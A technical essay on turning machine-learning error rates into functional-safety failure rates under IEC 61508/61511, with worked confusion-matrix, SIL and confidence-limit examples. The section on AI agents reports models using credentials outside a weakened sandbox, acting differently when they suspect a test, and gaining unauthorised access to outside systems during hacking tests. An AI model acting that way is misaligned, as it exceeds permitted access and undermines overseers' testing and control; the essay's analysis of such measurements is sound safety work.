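In high-demand mode, IEC 61511 permits either the PFD or the PFH and gives no guidance on choosing between them. Lundteigen and colleagues, from the Norwegian university NTNU and the research institute SINTEF, show how much can depend on the choice. Their example is a plant's flare system, which burns off gas when equipment has to be depressurised. A safety function must open a valve at a set pressure. If it fails, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure. The outlet is allowed to fail to open on demand at most once in 10,000 years.

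The example's figures allow the valve function 0.01 failures a year, which could make it SIL 1, 2 or 3, depending on how failures are counted and how often demands occur. Counted per demand, the function needs a PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2) with two demands a year and 0.0005 (SIL 3) with 20. Counted per hour, it needs a PFH of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1), regardless of the number of demands.

The PFH limit can be the stricter of the two. The components in the example have hidden dangerous faults at a combined rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, nearly four times the PFH limit. They can still meet the PFD target at two demands a year if engineers test them every 2,439 hours. The PFH for a single channel equals the fault rate λ, so finding a fault before the next demand does not lower it.

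The PFD route is also hard to follow in practice, because it requires 1.8 proof tests for every demand, and 18 if the tolerable frequency is ten times lower. At 20 demands a year, the stricter target would mean 359 tests a year, which Lundteigen and colleagues call unrealistic, partly because the testing would wear out the valve. They suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests, and ask for an industry guideline on how to do it. This is sensible for a valve, but less so for a learned model. A successful response confirms that the sensor and computer were working, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a different input.

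Part of the problem is that people use the PFD formula outside its range. *Hardware Reliability Metrics*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes a single-channel system that goes untested for its 20-year life and develops hidden faults slightly less than once in ten million hours. The PFH rules put it in SIL 3 if demands come just over once a year, but the PFD rules put it in SIL 2 if they come just under once a year, so it seems to become less adequate as demands become rarer. Under IEC 61508, however, the formula is meant for demands at least ten times further apart than the proof tests, so demands on this system would have to be at least 200 years apart.

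Multiplying D by the PFD beyond that range counts the same hidden fault again at every demand. But the first failed demand exposes the fault and someone repairs it, so hazardous events can't happen more often than the faults that cause them, however many demands there are. A model's misses have no such limit, because the model can err on each new demand.

The difference can be calculated. A fault that appears with time s left until the next test does harm only if a demand arrives within s. If demands arrive at random, that has probability 1 − e^(−Ds). Averaging over the whole interval gives, for hardware with rare faults,

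hazardous events per hour = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)]

The table applies this to hardware that develops one hidden fault per million hours and is tested yearly, giving it a PFD of 0.0044. It compares this hardware with a model that misses the same share of demands.

| Demands per year | Hazardous events per year from the hardware | Hazardous events per year from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
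| 1 | 0.0032 | 0.0044 |
| 100 | 0.0087 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.0088 | 44 |

With one demand every ten years, it makes no difference whether 0.0044 is an unavailability or a miss rate. At 10,000 demands a year, however, the model causes about 5,000 times as many hazardous events as the hardware. Using a miss rate in a calculation built for hardware in high-demand mode risks an error of this size.

The next edition of IEC 61508 is unlikely to resolve the matter for learned systems. The draft in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) keeps separate tables of targets for low-demand mode and for high-demand and continuous mode. IEC closed the final vote on the general part on 13 November 2026. That part now mentions artificial intelligence but mostly refers readers to other documents. In the scope that BSI, the British standards body,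 published for comment, the standard fully covers AI software only in "class I", which existing safety standards can handle. Class II software must also meet the requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the scope mentions SILs only for the hardware that runs the software.

### Frames, kilometres, cases and tasks

Machine-learning engineers often report errors per inference, which is neither per hour nor per demand. Suppose a camera system processes 10 frames a second and gets 1 frame in 10,000 wrong. It processes 36,000 frames an hour, so

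36,000 × 0.0001 = 3.6 wrong frames per hour

Comparing the 3.6 wrong frames per hour with the PFH table is meaningless, even though the figure is 360,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1, because a wrong frame is not necessarily a dangerous failure. The frames may be false alarms, or they may occur when nothing dangerous is in view. Even a real miss may do no harm if the system detects the person in the next frame, although errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together. Reducing the camera's rate to 5 frames a second would halve the number of wrong frames without making anyone safer.

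The unit should be an event that matters to the people at risk, and this varies with the system.

| Unit | Systems it suits | What else an hourly figure requires |
|---|---|---|
| Operating hour | Hardware; continuous control such as lane keeping | Nothing |
| Demand | Alarms, machine guards, emergency braking | Demands per hour |
| Kilometre | Driverless cars and trains | Average speed |
| Patient case | Diagnosis and triage | Cases per hour |
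| Task or session | AI agents and chatbots | Tasks per hour |

Distance is a natural unit for vehicles because passengers travel to get somewhere. One dangerous failure per million kilometres is 0.00005 failures per hour at an average of 50 km/h and 0.0001 at 100 km/h. But distance is only a stand-in for the number of demands. A kilometre of city street may include several pedestrians stepping into the road, and a kilometre of motorway usually includes none. For a function such as emergency braking, it is better to count failures per pedestrian who steps into the road.

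In medicine the case is usually the right unit, because doctors treat patients rather than images. A standard screening mammogram has four images. A model that misses a tumour in one image may find it in another, and each image of a healthy patient is another chance for a false alarm, so an error rate per image can't replace an error rate per patient. For missed tumours, only patients who have a tumour count as demands, and they are a small minority of those screened.

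Tasks and sessions are less uniform. A chatbot session may be one question or a whole afternoon's work, and a longer task has more opportunities for failure. A rate per task needs a description of the tasks, including their typical length.

### Percentages of test scenarios

Developers of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, often report how many test scenarios ended in unsafe behaviour. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers one such test of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The testers deliberately weakened the sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which the model ran. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

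The 3.1% is a per-demand figure, where a demand is a situation in which the agent could break out and has some reason to. It is useful for comparing models on the same test, but converting it to an hourly rate requires knowing how often such situations arise in real work. If a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day and 1 in 1,000 presents such a situation, the company should expect an incident about every three days, assuming the 3.1% carries over. If 1 in 10 does, it should expect 31 incidents a day.

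The 3.1% may also not hold in real use. Pogorelec reports that the model more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic thinks makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its failure probability in use will differ from the one measured in testing, even if the situations are identical.

Rates from monitoring have the opposite weakness, because they include much activity in which nothing could have gone wrong. Anthropic found unwanted behaviour by an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). A long task may need hundreds of completions. If each task takes 200, and the behaviour occurs independently in each completion, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 2% of tasks. If the behaviour tends to recur within the same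 task, fewer tasks would be affected.

Real incidents show how much the choice of denominator can change a failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

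Anthropic identified three of the cases after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. That scan found the same three cases and a fourth that the company had identified in the meantime, but no others as serious, so the rate was about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is roughly 2,600 times lower, almost entirely because the model had no comparable opportunity in most of the added transcripts. The first is closer to a rate per demand, but it applies only to hacking tests with the safeguards of the released models switched off.

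## How does a confusion matrix become a failure rate?

A confusion matrix is a table that counts a classifier's right and wrong outputs for each true class, using labelled test cases. To get a failure rate, an analyst divides the number of dangerous errors by the number of test cases in which the danger was present. The analyst then multiplies the result by how often such cases arise in use and by the share of these errors that nothing else in the system catches.

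### The four cells

Suppose a camera-based detector has to stop a machine when a person approaches. Its developers test it on 10,000 independent approaches and 90,000 cases with nobody present. An approach counts as detected if the detector reports the person in time to stop the machine, even if it gets some frames wrong. The detector misses 8 approaches and raises 450 false alarms.

| | Detector reports a person | Detector reports nobody |
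|---|---|---|
| Person present (10,000) | 9,992 true positives | 8 false negatives (misses) |
| Nobody present (90,000) | 450 false positives (false alarms) | 89,550 true negatives |

Engineers calculate several rates from these cells, and each has its own denominator.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all cases the detector gets right | (9,992 + 89,550) / 100,000 | 99.5% |
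| False negative rate: share of approaches it misses | 8 / 10,000 | 0.0008 |
| Recall, or sensitivity: share of approaches it detects | 9,992 / 10,000 | 0.9992 |
| False positive rate: share of empty cases with an alarm | 450 / 90,000 | 0.005 |
| Precision: share of alarms with a person there | 9,992 / 10,442 | 0.957 |

Only the 8 misses belong to the failure mode "person present but not detected". The false alarms only reduce production, so they need their own row in the FMEA worksheet with a lower severity. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues divide the errors of pedestrian detectors in the same way, with misses affecting pedestrians' safety and false alarms affecting passengers' comfort.

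The division is less clear for a car, because a false alarm can make it brake hard in front of someone else. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) found in *MTBF Model for AVs* that, at 130 km/h on a German motorway, a one-second false alarm could cause a severe collision only if the car behind was following at less than 20 metres. They therefore left false alarms out of their motorway calculation, but a team working on city traffic would have to check whether it could do the same.

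Recall and the false negative rate, or miss rate, add up to 1, so when recall is high, a small drop in recall can mean a large relative increase in the miss rate. In an example from Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a model recognises 470 construction signs and misses 10, for a recall of about 98%. The institute lowers this to about 95% to allow for the small number of signs and for doubts about the model's confidence scores. This adjustment raises the miss rate from about 2% to about 5%.

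### From eight misses to an hourly rate

The false negative rate is a failure probability per demand. If people approach the machine twice an hour, the hourly figure is

2 × 0.0008 = 0.0016 dangerous misses per hour

or one every 625 hours. Now suppose the machine also has a backstop, such as a pressure mat that stops it when someone steps too close, and that the mat catches 99% of the people the detector misses. The rate becomes

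0.0016 × 0.01 = 0.000016 dangerous misses per hour

or one in about seven years of continuous operation.

This machine has about 17,500 approaches a year, of which the detector alone would miss about 14. So many approaches put it far outside low-demand mode, so the hourly comparison is the relevant one. Both hourly figures are too high even for SIL 1, whose PFH band ends at 0.00001. Read as a PFD, 0.0008 would fall in the SIL 3 band, but the PFD bands apply only to low-demand mode. For model errors, the hourly comparison gives only a sense of scale.

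The calculation also works backwards. To bring the machine with its mat below 0.00001 an hour, the detector's miss rate would have to be under 0.00001 / (2 × 0.01) = 0.0005, or 5 misses in 10,000 approaches. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does this for a system that reads signs while an aircraft taxis. It uses a fault tree to derive the requirement that the system fail to confirm a particular sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. Because the system needs a minimum number of hits in a set of images to confirm a sign, the requirement can be converted into a limit on misses per image. A team that starts from the requirement knows before it sees the test results how many misses it can accept, so it is less tempted to find reasons why the number it got is good enough.

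### The accuracy shortcut

Some guidance uses 100% minus the accuracy as the failure rate, without the matrix. Ranjith (2026) advises teams to base the occurrence ranking on validation data and gives the example "if 94% accuracy, failure rate ~6%". The article, *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, appeared in the trade magazine Quality Digest in July.

Suppose a lesion detector is tested on 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have a lesion. A program that always answers "no lesion" is correct for 940 patients, so its accuracy is 94% even though it misses every lesion. A program that finds all 60 lesions but wrongly flags 60 healthy patients also has an accuracy of 94%. Missed lesions are the failure mode that matters most to patients, and in this test their rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100% at the same 94% accuracy.

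The rest of the article gives better advice than its example. Ranjith tells teams to consider real-world performance and how often each scenario arises, and later recommends monitoring sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases a model gets right) for each site and patient group. Sensitivity is the figure the calculation needs. But a busy team is likely to copy the one worked number it finds, which is wrong.

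The shortcut of using 1 minus the accuracy can overstate or understate the miss rate, so a team cannot treat it as a cautious approximation. For the person detector, it gives about 0.0046, nearly six times the miss rate of 0.0008. If the developers add 900,000 easy pictures of an empty floor to the test set and the detector raises no alarm on any of them, the accuracy rises to 99.95% and the shortcut gives 0.00046. This is little more than half the miss rate, because the detector still misses 8 people in 10,000.

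Treating the error rate on a test set as the failure rate is correct if every wrong answer does equal harm and the test cases occur in the same proportions as in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, equates the two in the simplest version of a test model for learned systems, but requires the proportions to match and gives an example of what happens when they don't. A supplier promises that its classifier will label 90% of pictures of dogs and cats correctly in Germany. The classifier is right about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. The classifier passes the first test and fails the second, although both testers calculated correctly.

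Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, which gives

(3/7) × 85% + (4/7) × 95% = 90.7%

so the supplier has just kept its promise. Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the results for dogs and cats, without taking another picture.

### Splitting the matrix by situation

The false negative rate avoids part of Wiesbrock's problem because it counts only approaches, so adding pictures of an empty floor does not change it. It still depends on which approaches the developers tested. Suppose they sort the 10,000 approaches by whether the person was in ordinary daylight or standing against a bright light.

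| Situation | Approaches tested | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 9,000 | 2 | 0.00022 |
| Backlit | 1,000 | 6 | 0.006 |

The detector is 27 times as likely to miss a backlit person. At a site where half the approaches are backlit, one person an hour arrives in each situation, and the rate before the backstop is

1 × 0.00022 + 1 × 0.006 ≈ 0.0062 dangerous misses per hour

This is nearly four times the 0.0016 calculated from the combined matrix. The general formula adds demand rates and a backstop to the earlier sum over situations:

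dangerous failures per hour = sum of D(s) × m(s) × u(s) over all situations s

where D(s) is the number of demands per hour in situation s, m(s) is the miss rate there, and u(s) is the share of misses that nothing downstream catches. An analyst should multiply within each situation before adding up, because the factors may be high in the same places. If the machine's backstop were a second camera instead of a mat, it might catch 99% of the misses in daylight but only 90% of those against the light. The rate at the half-backlit site would then be about 0.0006 an hour, nearly ten times what a backstop that caught 99% everywhere would give.

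Oboril and colleagues, from the carmakers' suppliers Intel and Mobileye, have published a similar formula. It multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision, then adds up the products over types of journey and ranges of speed. This assumes that the error and the dangerous situation are independent, which is reasonable within a narrow category, such as following a lorry in dry weather. Across a broad category, the assumption can make the estimate badly wrong. Heavy rain, for example, makes a camera miss more vehicles and also increases the car's stopping distance. Oboril and colleagues suggest that a team with little data may do better with one broad category, which is statistically sensible but makes the independence assumption less reliable.

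*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) splits the miss rate further. For each dangerous scenario, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, it multiplies how often the scenario arises by how often the perception system makes a mistake that could cause a crash, and by the share of those mistakes that do cause one. It breaks the mistake rate down by conditions such as lighting and weather. Some of the data can come from outside the project, from sources such as weather bureaus. If nobody knows what share of mistakes ends in a crash, the team can cautiously assume that all of them do.

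They also count only hazardous mistakes, whereas recall counts every missed vehicle. Missing a vehicle at a great distance may be harmless, but missing one within 20 metres may not be. A model can therefore improve its recall by getting better at detecting distant vehicles without becoming any safer.

Salay and colleagues include a term for dangerous situations that nobody listed, and the formula above needs one too. They suggest estimating it from an American catalogue of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and so leaves out 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers' crashes applies to automated drivers. The assumption looks optimistic, because a learned system may crash in situations that rarely trouble a person, and the catalogue would not include them.

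Deciding how finely to divide the situations takes judgement. Wiesbrock proposes dividing them until the failure rate is likely to be the same for every sample within a category, but admits that hardly anyone can do this systematically. Each division also leaves fewer tests in each category. The daylight rate above is based on only 2 misses and the backlit rate on 6, so the evidence for both is weak.

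Even a rough split helps with the FMEA worksheet. It shows that 6 of the 8 people the system missed were standing against the light, which gives the team a cause to investigate and perhaps a cheap remedy, such as a blind over the doorway.

### Errors, failures and backstops

In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer distinguish a classifier's errors, which are wrong answers, from its failures, in which it completely loses the ability to do its job. A failure may also happen because the computer running the classifier breaks down. They want the risk analysis to cover the computer's failures as well as the classifier's errors.

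In the example, if the computer fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, it adds only 0.00001 failures an hour to the 0.0016 from the detector's misses, before any backstop. An analyst who counted only the computer would leave out more than 99% of the total.

Kaindl and Kramer's definition of failure fits a crashed computer better than a momentary miss. A detector that misses one person and detects the next has not lost its ability to detect people, but the safety function did not protect the first person. For the occurrence column, it makes more sense to count a miss as a failure of the safety function whenever nothing else stops the machine.

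They also want limits on false positives and false negatives to apply only within an "applicability domain", the range of inputs for which the model is competent. Outside it, a classifier may decline to answer, which adds a third column to the confusion matrix. If the machine stops whenever the classifier declines to answer, only production is lost. If the machine keeps running, every unanswered case with a person present is a miss. Developers who drop these cases from the test will report too low a failure rate.

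The share of failures that the backstop misses, u(s), often has the weakest evidence of the three factors, because a team can test a backstop only on failures it has managed to produce. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that watches a model while it runs and that caught 29 of 31 silent failures, or 93.5%. A backstop that missed 2 in 31 would leave the person detector with about 0.0001 dangerous misses an hour, more than six times the figure for the 99% mat. Even if the monitor had caught all 31 failures, the trial would have been too small to establish a 99% catch rate.

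Simulation is another way to estimate this factor. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) deals with a system that predicts how a person beside a robot will move. A wrong prediction is dangerous only if the robot then makes harmful contact, so the formula is

dangerous failures per hour = cycles per hour × P(wrong prediction) × P(dangerous contact, given a wrong prediction)

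The researchers measure the share of wrong predictions on a test set, then simulate those predictions at random positions and angles around the robot to estimate what share lead to dangerous contact. Counting per cycle works here because multiplying by this second share removes the harmless errors. The random placement is the weak point, because contact will be more likely than in the simulation if workers spend most of their time where the robot hands over parts.

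### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Language models bring the same trouble with denominators. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test models on 6,000 difficult factual questions and tell them to answer only if they are confident. Each response is correct, partly correct, incorrect or a refusal to answer. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not answered)

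Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. When the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, and otherwise declined or got it partly right. The rate excludes correct answers, so it is not the share of all answers that were wrong.

The conversion to a share of all questions is simple:

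wrong answers per question = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Only Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher accuracy than Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a best score of 79% for Fable. Astra therefore failed to give a correct answer to at least 21% of the questions, and it answered at least 0.59 × 0.21, or about 12%, of all questions wrongly. If its accuracy were 70%, it would have answered about 18% wrongly.

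The results from 2025 show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Of the three models, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the fewest correct answers, but it also gave the fewest wrong ones because it declined to answer so often. For a product in which a wrong answer does harm and "I don't know" does not, the last column is the starting point for estimating a failure rate. It isn't the failure rate in use, because the test questions were chosen to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers, and most users ask easier ones.

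Accuracy can also hide an improvement. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was only 4 points higher. Wrong answers had fallen by almost half, mostly for reasons that accuracy does not measure. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, so the newer Astra's rate of 59% in November comes from a different test and does not show that the model had become worse.

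### Wrong labels

The counts in a confusion matrix are only as reliable as the labels. When a model rarely misses anyone, a few wrong labels can greatly change the measured miss rate.

Suppose the people who labelled the person detector's test overlooked 8 crouching figures and marked those cases "nobody present", and the detector overlooked them too. The matrix counts these 8 misses as true negatives. The true miss rate is 16 in 10,008, about twice the reported rate. An error this large takes only one wrong label in about 11,000 supposed true negatives. This kind of mistake is likely, because a person who is hard for a labeller to see is often hard for a detector to see.

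Labels can be wrong in the other direction as well. If 4 of the 8 reported misses turn out to be empty scenes that somebody labelled "person", the failure rate halves. Developers have a strong incentive to look for these errors, and checking 8 pictures takes a few minutes, while checking 89,550 true negatives takes weeks. But a team that re-examines only the apparent misses can only lower its estimated failure rate. Checking a random sample of the true negatives is fairer, but the sample would have to be large to find errors this rare. It may be more productive to check those where another sensor, such as the pressure mat, detected somebody.

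With language models, another model often does the labelling. Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the answers because it agreed with human graders better than the other models they tried. A grader that got 1 answer in 100 wrong would hardly affect a comparison between 59% and 92%, but it would be useless for measuring a failure rate of 0.0008.

An object detector draws a box around each person, so its miss rate also depends on how well the box must fit. The usual measure of fit is the area that the detector's box and the labelled box share, divided by the total area they cover. Si and colleagues point out that the minimum overlap determines whether a detection counts as true or false. With a strict minimum, a slightly misplaced box counts as an error, while a lax one allows a box that is well away from the person. A misplaced box may be good enough for a machine that only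 has to stop, but a car that has to steer around someone needs a better fit. The same detector can therefore have different miss rates in the two applications.

### Moving the threshold

The matrix also depends on the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more people but raises more false alarms. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example, and assume two approaches an hour and the 99% mat.

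| Threshold | Misses in 10,000 approaches | False alarms in 90,000 empty cases | Accuracy | Dangerous misses per hour after the backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 2,700 | 97.3% | 0.000006 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 450 | 99.5% | 0.000016 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 60 | 99.9% | 0.00006 |

Developers who tuned this detector for accuracy would choose 0.70, the most dangerous setting, which produces ten times as many misses as 0.30. Empty cases outnumber approaches nine to one in the test, so accuracy depends mostly on false alarms.

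If 18 empty cases arise every hour, the safest setting, a threshold of 0.30, produces about 13 false alarms a day, compared with about 2 at 0.50. Workers who have to restart a machine 13 times a day may find a way to switch the detector off, which would raise its miss rate to 100%.

A lower threshold helps mainly with borderline inputs. A person who scores 0.45 in poor light is missed at 0.50 and detected at 0.30. A person crouching in a blind spot may score 0.02, which is too low for any usable threshold. The 3 misses that remain at 0.30 may well be of this kind, in which case fixing them would require new training data or another sensor.

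Developers should choose the threshold on one set of data and measure the miss rate on another. If they try twenty thresholds on the same 10,000 approaches and report the best result, part of that result will be due to luck. If a technician raises the threshold after installation to stop the false alarms, the miss rate in the worksheet no longer applies to that machine.

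## How much evidence does a low occurrence figure need?

To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, a team needs about 3,000 independent, representative tests without a failure. A small team can manage that. But the number of tests grows in inverse proportion to the claimed rate, and the rates that standards set for the most critical functions would require far more tests than anyone can run. For those functions, the team needs other evidence or a weaker claim.

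### Confidence limits and the rule of three

The person detector in the last section missed 8 of 10,000 approaches, a rate of 0.0008. Another 10,000 approaches might have produced 5 misses or 12, so the measured rate could easily be too low. A cautious analyst uses an upper confidence limit instead. The one-sided 95% limit is the miss rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of a result this good or better. For k misses in n independent approaches, it is the value of p that solves

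0.05 = sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approaches out of n. For 8 misses in 10,000 approaches, p is about 0.00144, or 1.8 times the measured rate. At two approaches an hour, the detector could be missing 0.0029 people an hour rather than 0.0016, before the pressure mat catches any of them.

This is the exact binomial limit. When failures are rare, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and is easier to use. Let m be the expected number of failures in the whole test. The limit on m solves

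0.05 = sum of e⁻ᵐ × mⁱ / i! for i = 0 to k

and depends only on how many failures the team saw.

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit on the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 6.30 |
| 6 | 11.84 |
| 8 | 14.43 |

Dividing by the number of demands gives a limit per demand, and dividing by operating hours gives a limit per hour. The limits are looser for small categories. The detector's 2 misses in 9,000 daylight approaches give a limit of 0.0007, three times the measured rate. Its 6 misses in 1,000 backlit approaches give 0.012, twice the measured rate.

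The first row of the table uses the "rule of three". If n tests produce no failures, the upper limit is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when np is about 3. The rule applies to backstops too. To show that the mat catches at least 99% of the people the detector misses, the team would have to stage about 300 misses, and the mat would have to catch every one.

Suppose the team wants to show that the detector, without the mat, dangerously misses at most one person per million hours. At two approaches an hour, the detector can miss at most one in 2 million approaches, and showing this takes about 6 million independent approaches without a miss. One machine would need 3 million hours, or about 340 years, to record that many. If the team could rely on the mat to catch 99% of misses, 60,000 approaches would be enough.

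A detector's true miss rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing such a test. At half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through without a miss, and at a tenth of the limit it has a 74% chance. Teams that fail are tempted to try again with a fresh batch. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one batch, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20.

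As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It is also easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit. To give a probability for the rate itself, an analyst also has to say how likely different rates seemed before the test.

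### Why testing alone runs out

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) makes the best-known argument against proving very low failure rates by testing. It considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission, or a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure gives only a poor estimate of the rate.

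Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing a program's first six bugs reduced its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The expected test time depends on how often the system receives an input. A flight control system may process 10 inputs a second. If a system received only one input an hour and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to about 32 years. At one input a day, it would fall to about 16 months. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking the answers also takes time.

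The person detector is closer to the slow case, because the relevant event is an approach rather than a frame. Replaying 6 million recorded approaches of 10 seconds each would take 100 computers about a week, but recording and labelling 6 million different approaches would be much harder. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are correct.

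In their original paper of 1993, Littlewood and Strigini put the limits of testing in terms of future operation. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failure, and the assessor had no prior opinion about its failure rate. The probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. To conclude from the same test that it has an even chance of surviving a million hours, an assessor must have been almost that confident before testing began.

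People often cite Littlewood and Strigini as having set a fixed limit on the failure rate that testing can demonstrate, at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They denied this in 2011. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect and the money available, so a team should work it out for its own case.

Braband and Schäbe, who proposed counting model errors against the hardware budget, also consider whether a learned system's operating record could justify its safety integrity level (SIL). They give a minimum of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. By the rule of three, these hours show failure rates below 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, which are the strict end of the SIL 1 band and the lenient end of the SIL 4 band. The table uses the lenient end of every band.

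| SIL | Highest rate in the band, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 machines running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4 months |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years |

By this calculation, 3 million hours would be enough for SIL 2, so the SIL 1 figure is ten times stricter than the band requires. The lower levels look achievable for a manufacturer with many identical machines. But hours in an empty building test only the hardware, and someone has to notice every miss. Braband and Schäbe say such records are hard to accumulate in practice and conclude that assessors must examine the model itself. Examining the model can reveal a bad design, but it will rarely produce a failure rate for a large neural network.

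### A failure seen once, or never

Analysts often learn of a sporadic failure from a single report. Suppose a detector has run for 5,000 hours and was seen to miss one person. The obvious estimate is one miss per 5,000 hours. The 95% upper limit on the rate is one per 1,050 hours, and the 95% lower limit is one per 97,000 hours. These limits differ by a factor of 92, so the single event hardly narrows down the rate.

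With no misses observed, the upper limit would have been one per 1,670 hours. The first miss therefore raises the limit by only 58%, although it may change everyone's opinion of the machine. Some of that change is justified, because the miss proves that this failure can happen and may reveal its cause. If a saved recording reproduces the miss, measuring how often its trigger occurs is likely to improve the estimate more than waiting for a second miss.

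The count of hours has to include the time the system ran without a reported failure before the incident. An analyst who counts only from the week somebody complained will greatly overestimate the failure rate. The rate can also be underestimated, because earlier misses may have gone unnoticed. A detector doesn't log the people it fails to detect, so "one failure in 5,000 hours" may mean only that somebody noticed one.

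### What prior confidence can add

Bayesian inference combines test results with a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what the assessor believed about the failure rate before the test. When a test produces few or no failures, the choice of prior strongly affects the result. Statisticians have two standard priors for an assessor who knows nothing about the failure rate. After n tests without a failure, one gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n and the other about 1.9/n. The second limit is about a third lower solely because of the choice of prior.

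Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the need to choose a complete prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits those statements. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is confident to a degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε, and certain that it is no lower than some very small value. After k failures in n tests, the lowest justified confidence that the rate is below a claimed limit p is

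θ × L(x₁) / [θ × L(x₁) + (1 − θ) × L(x₃)], where L(x) = xᵏ × (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

L(x) is the likelihood of the test result if the failure rate is x. The method sets x₁ to the acceptable rate that makes the result least likely, and x₃ to the rate above the claimed limit that makes the result most likely.

Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the person detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. Before the test, the team is 90% confident that the detector misses no more than 1 in 100,000, and certain that it misses at least 1 in 100 million.

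| Misses in the test | Approaches needed, classical limit | Approaches needed, conservative Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 8,300 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 100,000 |

If the detector misses no one in the test, the team's prior confidence reduces the testing needed by almost three-quarters. If the team had been only 50% confident, it would have needed about 33,000 approaches, with no reduction. A single miss more than cancels the reduction. A detector that missed only 1 person in 100 million would almost never miss anyone in the test, so a sceptic can take one miss as strong evidence that the detector is bad.

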